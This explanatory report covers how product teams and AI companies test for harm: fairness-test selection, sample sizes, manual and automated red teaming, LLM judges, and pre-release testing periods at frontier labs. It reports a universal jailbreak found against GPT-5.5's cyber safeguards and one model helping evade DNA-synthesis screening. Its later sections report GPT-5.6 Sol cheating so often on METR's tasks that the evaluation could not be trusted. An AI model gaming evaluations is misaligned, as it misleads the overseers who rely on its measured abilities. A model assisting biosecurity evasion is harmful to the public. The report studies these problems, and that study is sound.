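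Thorn is more critical of what the companies have left undone. General filters for adult content can miss abuse material. Almost no openly released models have an adequate way to mark their output as AI-generated. Thorn also had not yet seen meaningful safeguards against people using coding tools to build apps that make fake nude pictures. Thorn and the UK government's AI Security Institute have since released a safety protocol that extends the original principles.

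### Methods that fit into existing work

Few product teams will adopt a whole framework for one new feature. It takes less work to add questions about harm to a review that the team already has to pass, such as the legal team's check of data requests. The request form could include questions about which groups the product might serve badly and whether the feature needs AI.

It could also ask whether the team may keep personal attributes for testing even if the model cannot use them. Unless someone keeps them, nobody can compare results between groups later. Settling this at the data request avoids a second negotiation just before launch.

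Privacy reviews are a promising place for such questions because practitioners already take privacy seriously. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared how practitioners rank responsible AI concerns, and privacy came first in all four. But a privacy lawyer may know little about fairness, and earlier research found that some legal teams saw measuring unfairness as itself a legal risk. A company would have to train its reviewers or send the answers to someone on the responsibility team. None of these studies tested whether added questions change what a team builds.

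Fairness checklists are inspired by the safety checklists of medicine and aviation. In 2020, when few practitioners used fairness checklists in their daily work, Madaio and colleagues published one they had designed with practitioners. Deng and colleagues report that by 2024, Madaio and a different group of colleagues were finding data scientists and product managers who rewrote checklist items and built them into their own tools. This is an improvement in use, but teams could also weaken the items when they rewrite them.

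One engineer told Yan and colleagues that checklists helped with thinking through a decision and gave more confidence in it, even when the checklists were not directly relevant. But that confidence is useful only if the decision is right, and an engineer who has ticked every box may be less likely to look for problems the list leaves out.

Many practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise, because they lacked the time and people to do it properly. eSafety's *Designing for Safety* (2026), a guide to preventing child sexual exploitation online, lists a related cause: incentives that turn legal compliance into a checkbox exercise. Better wording of review questions can help a little. A team can answer "Have you considered bias?" with a simple yes, but it has to think about "Which group is this most likely to fail, and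 who will test it by what date?", and a reviewer can follow up on the answer. Better wording doesn't help, though, if the team has no reserved capacity to run the test.

An impact-assessment template requires more than a checklist does, because the team has to describe what the product is for, whom it could affect, how it could hurt them and what the team will do about it. Deng and colleagues describe one that Bogucka and colleagues designed and evaluated in 2024 with AI developers and compliance specialists. Participants liked that it matched the requirements of the EU's AI Act and that developers could use it in their existing process. A team under deadline is less likely to skip a template that the company needs for legal reasons, though it can still fill it in after making all the important decisions.

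Farsight is a tool that prompts people to consider possible harms while they prototype an application with a large language model. Wang and colleagues designed it in 2024 with ten industry practitioners. Its main advantage is that it raises harms early, when a developer is still trying out ideas and can change the application in minutes. A reviewer who raises the same harm three months later has to ask for a place on the roadmap. However, Farsight cannot make the developer act on a harm, and its list of possible harms is useful only if someone is willing to work through it.

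The evidence for these methods is about whether practitioners use them, approve of them and become more aware of possible harms. In one study, practitioners said a Google guidebook on designing AI products had helped them see risks to customers that they had overlooked. No study described here showed that products built with a checklist, a template or Farsight harmed fewer people. Showing that would take a controlled experiment that compared harms after release, which would be slow and expensive.

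### Harms that appear only in use

A common objection is that designers cannot foresee what people will do with a product. Howell (2026), in *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, questions whether companies can design for safety under such uncertainty. Recommender systems illustrate the difficulty because engineers can fully test them only on real users. One engineer in the study by Yan and colleagues said it was "not rare" to detect another bias after releasing a model.

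eSafety reports that in March 2024, monitoring at Westpac, an Australian bank, flagged a suspicious payment by a teenage customer. Somebody had obtained intimate images from the teenager online and used them to extort $500. Investigators found other possible victims linked to the same suspects and the same banking feature. Westpac's designers had apparently not planned for this harm. The bank switched off the relevant features for children, and it now assesses the risks to vulnerable customers when it develops or reviews a feature.

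A design review might have caught this if someone had asked how a criminal could use the feature to get money from a child, but it might also have missed it. The bank limited the damage because it could detect unusual payments, had staff who could talk to the victim, and could turn features off for one group of customers. All of these are much easier to put in place before launch than during an emergency.

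Because a team cannot predict every harm, it has reason to plan at the design stage for finding harms later. It can decide what it will log, how users will report problems, and who will read the reports. It can also make risky features easy to switch off, and plan a staged release so that a harm reaches fewer people before someone notices. A recommender team can decide in advance which groups it will compare once real data arrives. These choices take some engineering time early on, even if the product turns out to be harmless.

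### What small companies can do

Small companies have the most to gain from avoiding expensive repairs, but they also have the fewest people to do the preventive work. In its guide for start-ups, eSafety warns that ignoring child safety early leads to costly retrofits, and that adding moderation tools late can create overwhelming backlogs. Its claim that putting safety first "doesn't slow you down" is too optimistic for a company with three engineers. The same guide lists the cost of safety work and a lack of tools and expertise among the barriers for small firms.

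The first steps can take little time and money, though. Two founders can work through the two start-up modules together in three hours or less, which is at most six working hours in total. A start-up doesn't have to build a detector for known child abuse images, because Microsoft and Google offer free or low-cost tools. Somebody still has to connect the tool, handle the matches and report them. eSafety advises start-ups that aren't ready for this to plan for it, so that they can handle the reports when they switch the tool on.

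Ready-made tools help less with fairness, because a free toolkit doesn't supply the right test data. A start-up may therefore do better to narrow its product. For example, a company building a homework app could leave out private messaging until it has someone to moderate it, and a company with recordings of only two accents could sell its speech recogniser for those accents first.

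## Choosing harm tests when there is no time for all of them

A speech recogniser with five possible harms, ten groups of speakers and four main uses has 200 combinations to test. At 20 person-days per test, as in the planning example, testing them all would take 4,000 person-days, but the team has 24. Teams therefore leave most combinations untested, and their choice of tests determines whose problems they can find.

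### Rules for narrowing the list

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied how product teams make this choice. Their 33 participants came from ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers interviewed product managers about each team's work. Seven teams then attended two 90-minute workshops to design a disaggregated evaluation of their own product, and the other three declined.

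Each team named many more groups than one evaluation could cover, and participants discussed which to put first more than anything else in the workshops. They ranked groups by how severe the harm seemed, how easily they could get data or fix the fault, how bad the publicity might be, and how much the customer or market mattered. The responsibility staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues also considered how many people a product reached and how much legal risk it carried.

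These rules can give very different answers. Suppose the speech recogniser has these four groups of users:

| Group | Share of users | What an error costs them | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| British English speakers | 20% | Repeating a request | Already collected |
| People with a speech impairment | 1% | Being unable to call for help | None |
| Call-centre staff at the largest customer | 5% | Slower work | The customer would supply it |
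| Speakers of a small-market language | 3% | Repeating a request | None |

A team that chooses tests by severity of harm would start with people who have a speech impairment. If it chose by number of users or ease of testing, it would start with British English speakers, and if it chose by the importance of the customer, it would start with the call centre. The team would not start with speakers of the small-market language under any of these rules, even if the recogniser makes the most errors with them.

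Testing for the most severe harms first is probably the easiest rule to defend, but the participants couldn't measure severity. Many teams had no process for asking affected people about their experience, so they relied on their own impression of how bad a harm would be. One participant suggested multiplying the severity of a harm by the share of users affected. Suppose a team scores being unable to call for help as 10 and having to repeat a request as 1. If the first harm affects the 1% of users with a speech impairment and the second affects the 20% who speak British English, the results are 0.1 and 0.2. The team would prioritize the harm to British English speakers, based on severity scores that somebody guessed.

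Choosing tests by the number of users affected makes good use of a small staff. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed looked for models that feed many other parts of a product, because one repair there helps all of those parts. A large number of affected users also helped them show their managers that the work mattered. But a small group of users can have a very high error rate, partly because the training data contains few examples of it.

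Choosing tests because they are easy has a similar problem. One team in the workshops considered testing for speakers of British English because it could fix any fault there quickly, although, as Madaio and colleagues point out, these speakers are unlikely to get especially bad results. Another team prioritized people who dictate their CVs because it was already working with an accessibility group, and in that case the easy choice was a good one. Several teams without demographic data thought of quickly collecting it from their own colleagues, but one participant noted that the data would cover only people who "type like us, talk like us".

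Choosing tests by legal exposure is the best of these rules for getting a product team to act. A participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement from executives. But the law covers only some harms. For example, a hiring law doesn't help people whose voice assistant misunderstands them at home.

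Engineers can also turn a legal rule into a test much cruder than the law. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) criticises popular fairness toolkits for doing this with an American rule of thumb about hiring. Under that rule, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If an employer selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 84% and the software shows a pass. A court could still find discrimination, because it can also consider how reliable the difference is and whether the employer had a good reason for the selection method.

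Some participants imagined newspaper headlines about poor results to help them rank groups. One expected that poor results for speakers of African-American English would attract more attention, and do more harm, than poor results for British speakers. Publicity can bring attention to serious harms, but ranking groups this way favours people who can make a complaint go viral. It also directs teams towards faults that have already embarrassed another company.

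### How business priorities decide which groups get examined

The customer is often not the person the product can hurt. One team in the study by Madaio and colleagues built a fraud detector for money-transfer companies. Those who worked on catching fraud wanted a strict model, while the commercial side wanted a more flexible one that would flag fewer clients. A team member said the disagreement nearly became "a literal fight". The two sides eventually agreed on how to measure overall performance, but nobody had asked the people whose transfers the system might wrongly flag. The team's technical manager said the customer defines the best metric. That approach lets the customer shape the fairness test before anyone discusses demographic groups.

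Market priorities had a similar effect. On almost every team, participants said their company ranked countries and languages in tiers and released products in the top tier first, often in English for North America. They said releases followed market opportunities and did not appear to depend on fairness evaluations, although releasing in tiers could in principle let a team test one market properly before moving to the next. A product manager whose team worked on text prediction worried that people in a lower tier would get a useful feature two years late and fall further behind.

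Several teams also had managers who wanted evidence of harm before they would pay for an evaluation, but the teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence. A small pilot might provide enough to persuade them. At 30 recordings an hour, someone can label 100 recordings of a neglected accent in half a day. If the recogniser fails on 20 of them and normally fails on 5 in 100, the team has evidence to show a manager.

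Some participants asked for a company-wide list of groups. Each team would choose groups from the list and explain its choices. Teams would not have to start from scratch, and a reviewer could see which groups a team had considered. Madaio and colleagues were sceptical, because the people writing the list would face the same commercial pressure as the teams.

The researchers followed the teams only while they planned an evaluation, not while they carried it out, so the teams may not have tested the groups they ranked first. Six of the seven workshop teams worked on language products.

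### Settling for a satisfactory test

Smith and colleagues use "pragmatic fairness" to describe how business constraints lead teams to accept a satisfactory evaluation instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of decision satisficing. The study's 21 experts described three constraints: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need for managers' support. Madaio also co-wrote this study, so its agreement with the workshop study is not fully independent.

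Competing interests affect which harms a team tests first and how far it goes in fixing them. One expert recommended starting with obvious concerns to get the evaluation going quickly, and leaving the full list of possible harms for later. Three experts said that when fixing problems, they chose the fairest model that still met the company's performance target. One gave the example of allowing only a small drop in users' engagement with their feed.

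Teams that can't reach users or get demographic data use substitutes. One expert, whose team could not reach users around the world, set up test accounts, such as one for a nurse in Bangladesh, to see what the system would recommend. Others had no demographic data, so they measured inequality across the whole platform with the Gini coefficient, a number that shows how unevenly something is shared. It can show that a few musicians get nearly all the listeners, but not whether most of those musicians are men.

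Because experts need managers' support, they tend to choose simple measures and groups that are already familiar to the business. A music service might compare large and small producers because its managers already do. Smith notes that this comparison may also capture some social inequality, since small producers may have less money for equipment and marketing. Some experts also waited for complaints on social media, which give managers a clear reason to act but arrive after somebody has been harmed.

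The strongest case for settling for a partial test is that no complete test exists. Definitions of fairness can conflict, and several experts thought that any system would be unfair in some respect. One expert said it was impossible to try a model on 4,000 people from every country in the two weeks before shipping. A team that waits for an ideal test will probably ship the product untested. A simple test, such as a trial with 40 people, may find a serious fault that engineers can repair before launch, and it gives managers a measure they understand and may pay to improve.

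This argument justifies a limited test for now. It becomes an excuse when the team runs the same limited test release after release despite having had the time or money to extend it, when the team presents the test as if it covered everyone, or when nobody would act on a bad result. A reviewer can check the last of these by asking the team, before the test, which result would make it change the product or delay the launch. If the team will accept only fixes that don't affect the main product metric, the "fairest possible model" may be the one it already had.

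Even a simple measure should track the harm that people care about. One of Smith's experts writes out in plain English, from an affected person's point of view, what a rise or fall in the measure would mean. The expert then looks for ways to improve the number without helping anybody. This takes very little time and could save a team from spending ten days measuring the wrong thing.

### How many cases a test needs

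A team that has chosen its groups also has to decide how many cases to collect from each. Suppose the team spends all ten person-days allowed for test data on labelling recordings. At 30 an hour and eight hours a day, it can label 2,400. It wants to know whether the recogniser makes more errors with one accent than with another. The true error rates, which the team does not know, are 5% and 8%.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, where the team tolerates no gap at all, it is:

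n = (1.96 + z)² × (v₁/p + v₂/(1 − p)) / d²

Here n is the total number of cases, p is the share from the first group, and d is the gap between the error rates, 0.03 in this example. Each v is an error rate multiplied by one minus that rate, which gives 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. z sets the chance of detecting the gap, called power, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

With 2,400 cases split equally between two accents, the formula gives a z of about 1.03, or a power of about 85%. If the team splits the same cases equally among ten accents, each gets 240, and a comparison of two accents uses only 480 cases. z falls to about −0.62 and the power to about 27%.

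| How the team uses 2,400 recordings | Chance of detecting 5% against 8% | Gap it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two accents, 1,200 each | 85% | About 3 points |
| Two accents, 2,160 and 240 | 38% | About 6 points |
| Ten accents, 240 each, for any one such comparison | 27% | About 7 points |

In the second row, the team labels recordings as they come in, and only a tenth of users have the less common accent, the one with the 8% error rate. The team does the same amount of work as in the first row, but most of it goes into an accent it already has plenty of data on. Choosing the recordings by accent before labelling them raises the chance of detecting the gap from 38% to 85%.

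With ten accents, a report of "no gap found" is weak evidence that there is no gap, because the test misses a real gap of three points nearly three times out of four. Even if two accents both show a 6% error rate in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between them extends about four points in either direction. To detect a three-point gap with 80% power in each comparison, the team would need about 1,056 recordings per accent, or 10,560 in total, which would take 44 days to label.

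Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Ten accents make 45 pairs, so even if the recogniser works equally well for all ten, about two pairs will show a significant gap by chance. The team can use a stricter threshold, but then it misses even more of the real gaps.

Some measures use only part of the data. For example, a team measuring how often a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants can use only the data on qualified applicants. If one applicant in five is qualified, 1,200 applicants per group include only 240 usable cases. If the groups' error rates are 5% and 8%, the test then has only a 27% chance of detecting the difference.

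Under the usual test, teams also benefit from collecting too little data, because a small test rarely finds a gap and the product passes. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal audits might reverse the burden of proof, so the team has to show that the product is fair. For example, a company could require the whole 95% interval for the gap to lie below three percentage points. A recogniser that truly has a 5% error rate with both accents would pass about 92% of the time with 1,200 recordings per accent, but only about 33% of the time with 240. A product manager who wants to launch would therefore have a reason to pay for more data.

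Some groups are too small for any test result to count as proof of unfair treatment. If a product rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all three members of a three-person group one time in eight by chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) offers a way to calculate this limit, so a team can find out before labelling any data whether a group is large enough for a test to provide such proof. Small groups are common even in research data. In a benchmark for clinical risk models, *KAISEN* (2026) reports a median of 308 patients per group, and only 30 patients who were both Black and uninsured.

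A team can learn more about small groups by analysing them together. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a method that gives reliable estimates even for some groups with fewer than 25 cases. The method needs no extra labelling, but someone on the team has to understand the statistics. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group that is too small to test as unresolved. The team can then collect more data, combine the group with similar ones, or look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how they relate to group membership. A team that can't label more data could at least examine the features, which may take an afternoon.

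### Human testers, automated tests and shared pipelines

Labelled comparisons work best when a team knows what counts as an error. For chatbots and other generative products, teams also use red teaming, by hand or with software. Some companies also build a shared pipeline that runs the same measurements on many products.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual red teaming | Skilled people for every round | Slow | Harms the testers don't think of or have no time to try |
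| Automated tests | Setting up and checking, then little for each run | Fast enough to repeat after each change | Harms outside the script, and faults the automated judge can't see |
| Shared pipeline | High at first, then spread over many products | Fast for products that fit it | Harms peculiar to one product, and any mistake built into the shared measure |

None of the studies here ran all three on the same product, so the comparison is qualitative. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, demanding and sometimes inconsistent, and concludes that automation greatly reduces its time and cost. The review is mainly about security, where a successful attack is often easier to define than an insulting or misleading answer.

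The best figures comparing automated and manual attacks come from a platform where people try to break AI systems in set challenges. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Fully automated attempts succeeded more often (76.9%) than those that combined automated and manual work (63.1%). But only 3% to 5% of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled than the rest. Each challenge also has a known goal, whereas a product team often doesn't know which harm it is looking for.

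Automation can also spare testers hours of reading or watching disturbing material. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) accepts this argument but warns that relying too heavily on automation can reduce testers' control over their work and make their expertise less effective. The paper doesn't measure these effects, but they are plausible, since people who only approve a program's output get little practice at finding new faults.

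Most automated tests of generative systems need a second model, called a judge, to decide whether each answer is harmful. A judge can read thousands of answers, so a team can cover many more topics. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) acknowledges this benefit but questions whether judges measure what their users think they do. The paper also warns that using a judge to train or filter a system can make that system only superficially safe.

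A judge also can't find a fault without seeing the evidence. If it reads a chatbot's answer about a refund but not the company's refund policy, it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that judges miss such defects, and that acting on their reports automatically can add new ones. In some cases, a system that revised its own answers this way ended up worse than if it had left them unchanged. The paper recommends checking repairs with something other than the judge or the model.

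Speed can also make the judging worse. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes two versions of a compliance judge. One has to reason through a checklist before it answers. The other has to be fast because it scores live conversations, so it gives its score directly, and its developers don't use it to measure validity. A product manager who sees only a score between 0 and 1 may not know which version produced it.

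To find out how far to trust its judge, a team can have a person check some of the verdicts. At the labelling speed above, the person can check 240 in a day. If they agree with the judge on 216 of them, the agreement rate is 90%, give or take about four points. The team should look separately at answers to different groups, because a judge that is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse with one dialect.

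Automated tests are most useful when they run before every release. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a deployed product whose release process includes them, so a poor result can stop a new version. This keeps a busy team from forgetting to run the tests, but the team can easily stop looking for harms they don't cover.

Responsibility staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they build a shared pipeline gradually. They try a measure on one product, check that it is useful, help a few other teams adopt it, and then add it to the company's common tools. Some put fairness measures into the system that engineers use to compare two versions of a product, so engineers see the fairness result beside the business result without having to ask for it. However, one participant warned that getting people to act on the measure was a separate problem.

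Teams can share the definition of a harm as well as the software. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) presents an IBM tool for writing criteria for a judge, trying them out, and sharing them with colleagues in a standard format. This saves each team from writing its own definition of a harmful answer, but a poor definition will spread just as easily. Some staff in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues preferred to extend a product's existing tests when a problem was urgent, because a tool general enough for every team took too long to build.

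Public testing pipelines could help companies that lack the resources to build their own. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents one for the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The pipeline first gives a model harmful requests from public benchmarks, but leaves those results out of the final score because the model may have seen the same requests in training. It then rewords or reframes each request without changing the harm, and people check that the meaning is the same. Finally, it places the request in a simulated job with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish a task. A team that runs only public benchmarks skips the last two stages, so a good score may partly reflect what the model memorized in training.

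### What organisations stop red teams from finding

Red teamers can also have the skills and tools to find a harm but not be free to look for it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do or manage red teaming of generative AI, or work closely with those who do. Two interviews were pilots, and the paper's counts appear to cover only the other 15. Five of those 15 people were university researchers, so the study is not only about product teams.

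Eleven participants described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four said it came just before release. A serious finding at that point threatens the launch. One tester said the boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the team should let the defenders win. Another team found that it could interrupt a weather-prediction system by reaching the sensors that fed it. Senior managers had liked the team's earlier, more entertaining results and considered using them for publicity, but they were furious about this finding and ordered the team to stop.

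Managers also narrowed the tests in advance. At one social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords that the system must not produce, and they discussed only those keywords. A government project used a list of four to five thousand terms. Such lists are quick to work through and easy to report, but they miss harmful answers made of ordinary words. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators were then unlikely to single it out.

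Familiarity with the model also limited testing. One tester said that colleagues who knew how the developers had trained it looked for faults in predictable places. By contrast, an outside expert said a manager had told testers to avoid attacks already described online, because engineers would have fixed them. That assumption needs testing, because an old fault can return when engineers change the model.

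Red teams were also small and junior compared with the engineers who defended the system. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Eleven of the 15 participants had high hopes for automation, but they didn't rely on the available tools because they found them inaccurate or badly suited to their work. Some used AI for narrower jobs, such as rewriting one piece of test material in many ways.

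Most of the participants were in their twenties, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Even so, the accounts that Ren and colleagues collected suggest that a red team's failure to find serious problems can be due as much to the limits on the test as to the safety of the product.

### What a test report must state

Readers can judge a result only if they also know what the team didn't test. For comparisons between groups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing the raw gaps, their confidence intervals, the number of cases in each group and the smallest gap the test could detect. A useful report also needs to include which groups and harms the team considered, which it dropped, and who decided. Red teaming has no settled reporting standard, but a team can easily record how long people tested and what they were not allowed to try.

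For the speech recogniser, a short report might contain the following:

| The report states | Example |
|---|---|
| Which version the team tested | The March version; engineers have since retrained the model, and nobody has repeated the test |
| Whom the results apply to | Adults using the app at home; the recordings come from volunteers, who may speak more clearly than most users |
| What the team left out, and why | Eight accents, for lack of labelling time; people with a speech impairment, for lack of data |
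| Who chose the groups, and by what rule | The product manager, by number of users |
| Cases and errors in each group | Accent A: 60 errors in 1,200 recordings (5%). Accent B: 96 in 1,200 (8%) |
| The gap and its uncertainty | 3 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 5 |
| The smallest gap the test could reliably find | About 3 points, detected 80% of the time |
| Which groups remain unresolved | Accent C: 4 errors in 40 recordings from an older test; the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 23% |
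| Who or what judged the answers | One labeller; a second person checked 240 recordings and agreed on 228 |
| The limits on red teaming | Two people for 30 hours each; a manager excluded the payment feature |

The summary should list the untested groups and unresolved results beside the main finding. Otherwise, the managers deciding on the launch may read "tested for accent bias" and assume the team tested all ten accents.

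## Testing time before launch at the leading AI companies

Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also test under deadlines, but some of the harms they test for are much larger, such as a new model helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. They often let a few outside organisations test a model before release, and some of these organisations publish how long they had. These figures are better evidence about testing time than the interviews with ordinary product teams.

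### Two reports of rushed testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that company leaders had set the launch date and staff had then fitted a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. The article's three sources were anonymous, and one said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

A member of the team responsible for the tests, also anonymous, agreed that they took one week but said this was enough. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it would let managers keep the launch date without releasing a faulty version. Still, the same person called the timing "squeezed",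 and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, citing eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for six months before its release in 2023, with the newer o3, which testers had for days. TechBriefly also reports that testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. A one-week test would probably miss such capabilities, unless testers have since become much faster.

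### How long outside testers had

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that companies and outside testers had published. Most of the figures come from system cards, the safety documents that companies publish about their models. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some figures may be wrong. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives exact dates for a more recent model.

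SecureBio tests whether models could help with biological weapons, and METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol but does not say how many days the testing took. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model that the company may still be training.

| Model and release | Tester | Time | Final version? | Who gave the figure |
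|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | No, an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI, via miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Not given | OpenAI (15 days) and METR (three weeks), via miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access from four weeks before release | Not given | METR, partly via miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access from 7 days before launch | No, an early snapshot | Anthropic, via miclchen |
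| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Not given | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Not given | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | OpenAI, via miclchen |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days | Launch candidates for the last 7 days | SecureBio |

The companies also run their own tests, and the table doesn't show how long those take. Most periods for outside testers are between one and three weeks, and they have not clearly become shorter since early 2025. "Months to days" therefore describes the change since GPT-4 better than it describes more recent changes. The Financial Times account also didn't apply to every tester of o3, because METR had at least 15 days.

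Most of the testing periods are shorter than the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends. The code regards at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks. METR got access to GPT-5 almost exactly four weeks before release but spent only three weeks testing it. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, 15% of the recommended time.

The published testing periods may also be longer than usual. Many companies don't disclose how long outsiders had, and in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers complained of getting days instead of the weeks they used to get. Testers may be reluctant to complain publicly because companies give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve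 METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Testing time and the pace of releases

OpenAI issued four safety documents in 75 days in 2026: the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (dated 3 September), *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October), the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* for GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November). The gaps between them were 34, 19 and 22 days. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on the day OpenAI published the addendum. An outside organisation that spent four weeks testing each model would often be testing two at once, with the same few specialists.

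But frequent releases don't fully explain the short tests. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 more than two months (73 days) after Opus 4.5, and AISI had only three working days to test it. Testing time depends mainly on how long a company waits between having a version worth testing and launching it, and that wait can be short even when releases are infrequent.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep testing short. Mills (2026) reported in September, in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and were under pressure to keep offering better models to justify those valuations.

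### What a short test leaves out

When testing periods are short, evaluators are more likely to use existing tests than develop new ones. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people or work against them, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. According to miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Anthropic launched the model without Apollo's assessment.

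Tests that involve extra training also take time. Someone who wants to misuse a model might train it further on specialist data, so a cautious tester does the same and measures how dangerous the model becomes. OpenAI had committed to such tests, which require custom data and outside experts. But according to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included a result for GPT-4o after extra training on a biological task, but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that there is no standard requirement for this kind of training and that it documents its methods openly.

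Short testing periods also limit repeat runs. A model can fail a task once and succeed the next time, so testers need several attempts at each. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each attempt takes the model eight hours, and the tester can run 20 attempts at a time. Five attempts at every task would take just over eight days. In three days, the tester could finish only 180 attempts, fewer than two per task. Testers told Axios that they often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. If a limit allowed only five attempts at a time, the full test would take about 33 days.

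More testing time doesn't make every measurement reliable. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Tasks that are harder to cheat on might have produced a better estimate, but METR did not attribute the problem to a lack of time.

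Testers who get only a few days also tend to miss the last changes before launch. In April 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The technique reliably got past the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The fix may have worked, but OpenAI's statement is the only public evidence that it did.

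The longer testing period for GPT-6.2 Astra allowed time to find a fault, fix it and test the new version. SecureBio asked the model to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the fault on 30 October, four days after getting access. It received updated configurations on 6 November, and the new version refused every request. With the filters on, OpenAI's system had blocked the requests all along, so the fault was in a second layer of protection.

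Finding and repairing this fault took 11 days. If SecureBio had received the model a week before launch, it could have reported the fault on the fourth day, but OpenAI would have had only three days for a repair that took seven. OpenAI would then have had to delay the launch, or release the model with the fault and rely on the filters.

### Results that came out after the launch

Outsiders can use a safety document to decide whether to adopt a model only if they have it in time. The system card for GPT-4o describes red teaming that continued until late June 2024, so OpenAI must have published it more than a month after the launch on 13 May. By contrast, OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on the day of release, with a change log for later revisions.

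Outside testers' reports can also appear late. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers attacks on a simulated company network with the models' safeguards switched off. It came out on 1 December, two weeks after the GPT-6.2 card and almost three months after the GPT-6 Astra card, too late for a security manager deciding in September how to prepare for GPT-6 Astra.

Testing can finish before launch even when the results are published afterwards. SecureBio gave OpenAI its final report four days before GPT-6.2 Astra's release and published a summary 15 days after it. OpenAI could therefore act on the findings before launch, though nobody outside the company could check whether it had.

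### How the companies defend shorter testing

OpenAI's main reply to the Financial Times was that automation now lets it do more testing in a day. This is a good reply to anyone who compares only the number of days, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

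The GPT-6 Astra card has separate sections on jailbreaks, mental health, deception and how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, so readers can see that OpenAI tests for many harms. It is harder for them to check whether these tests find what experts would have found with more time. Automation saves less time on tests that need newly designed experiments or specially trained models.

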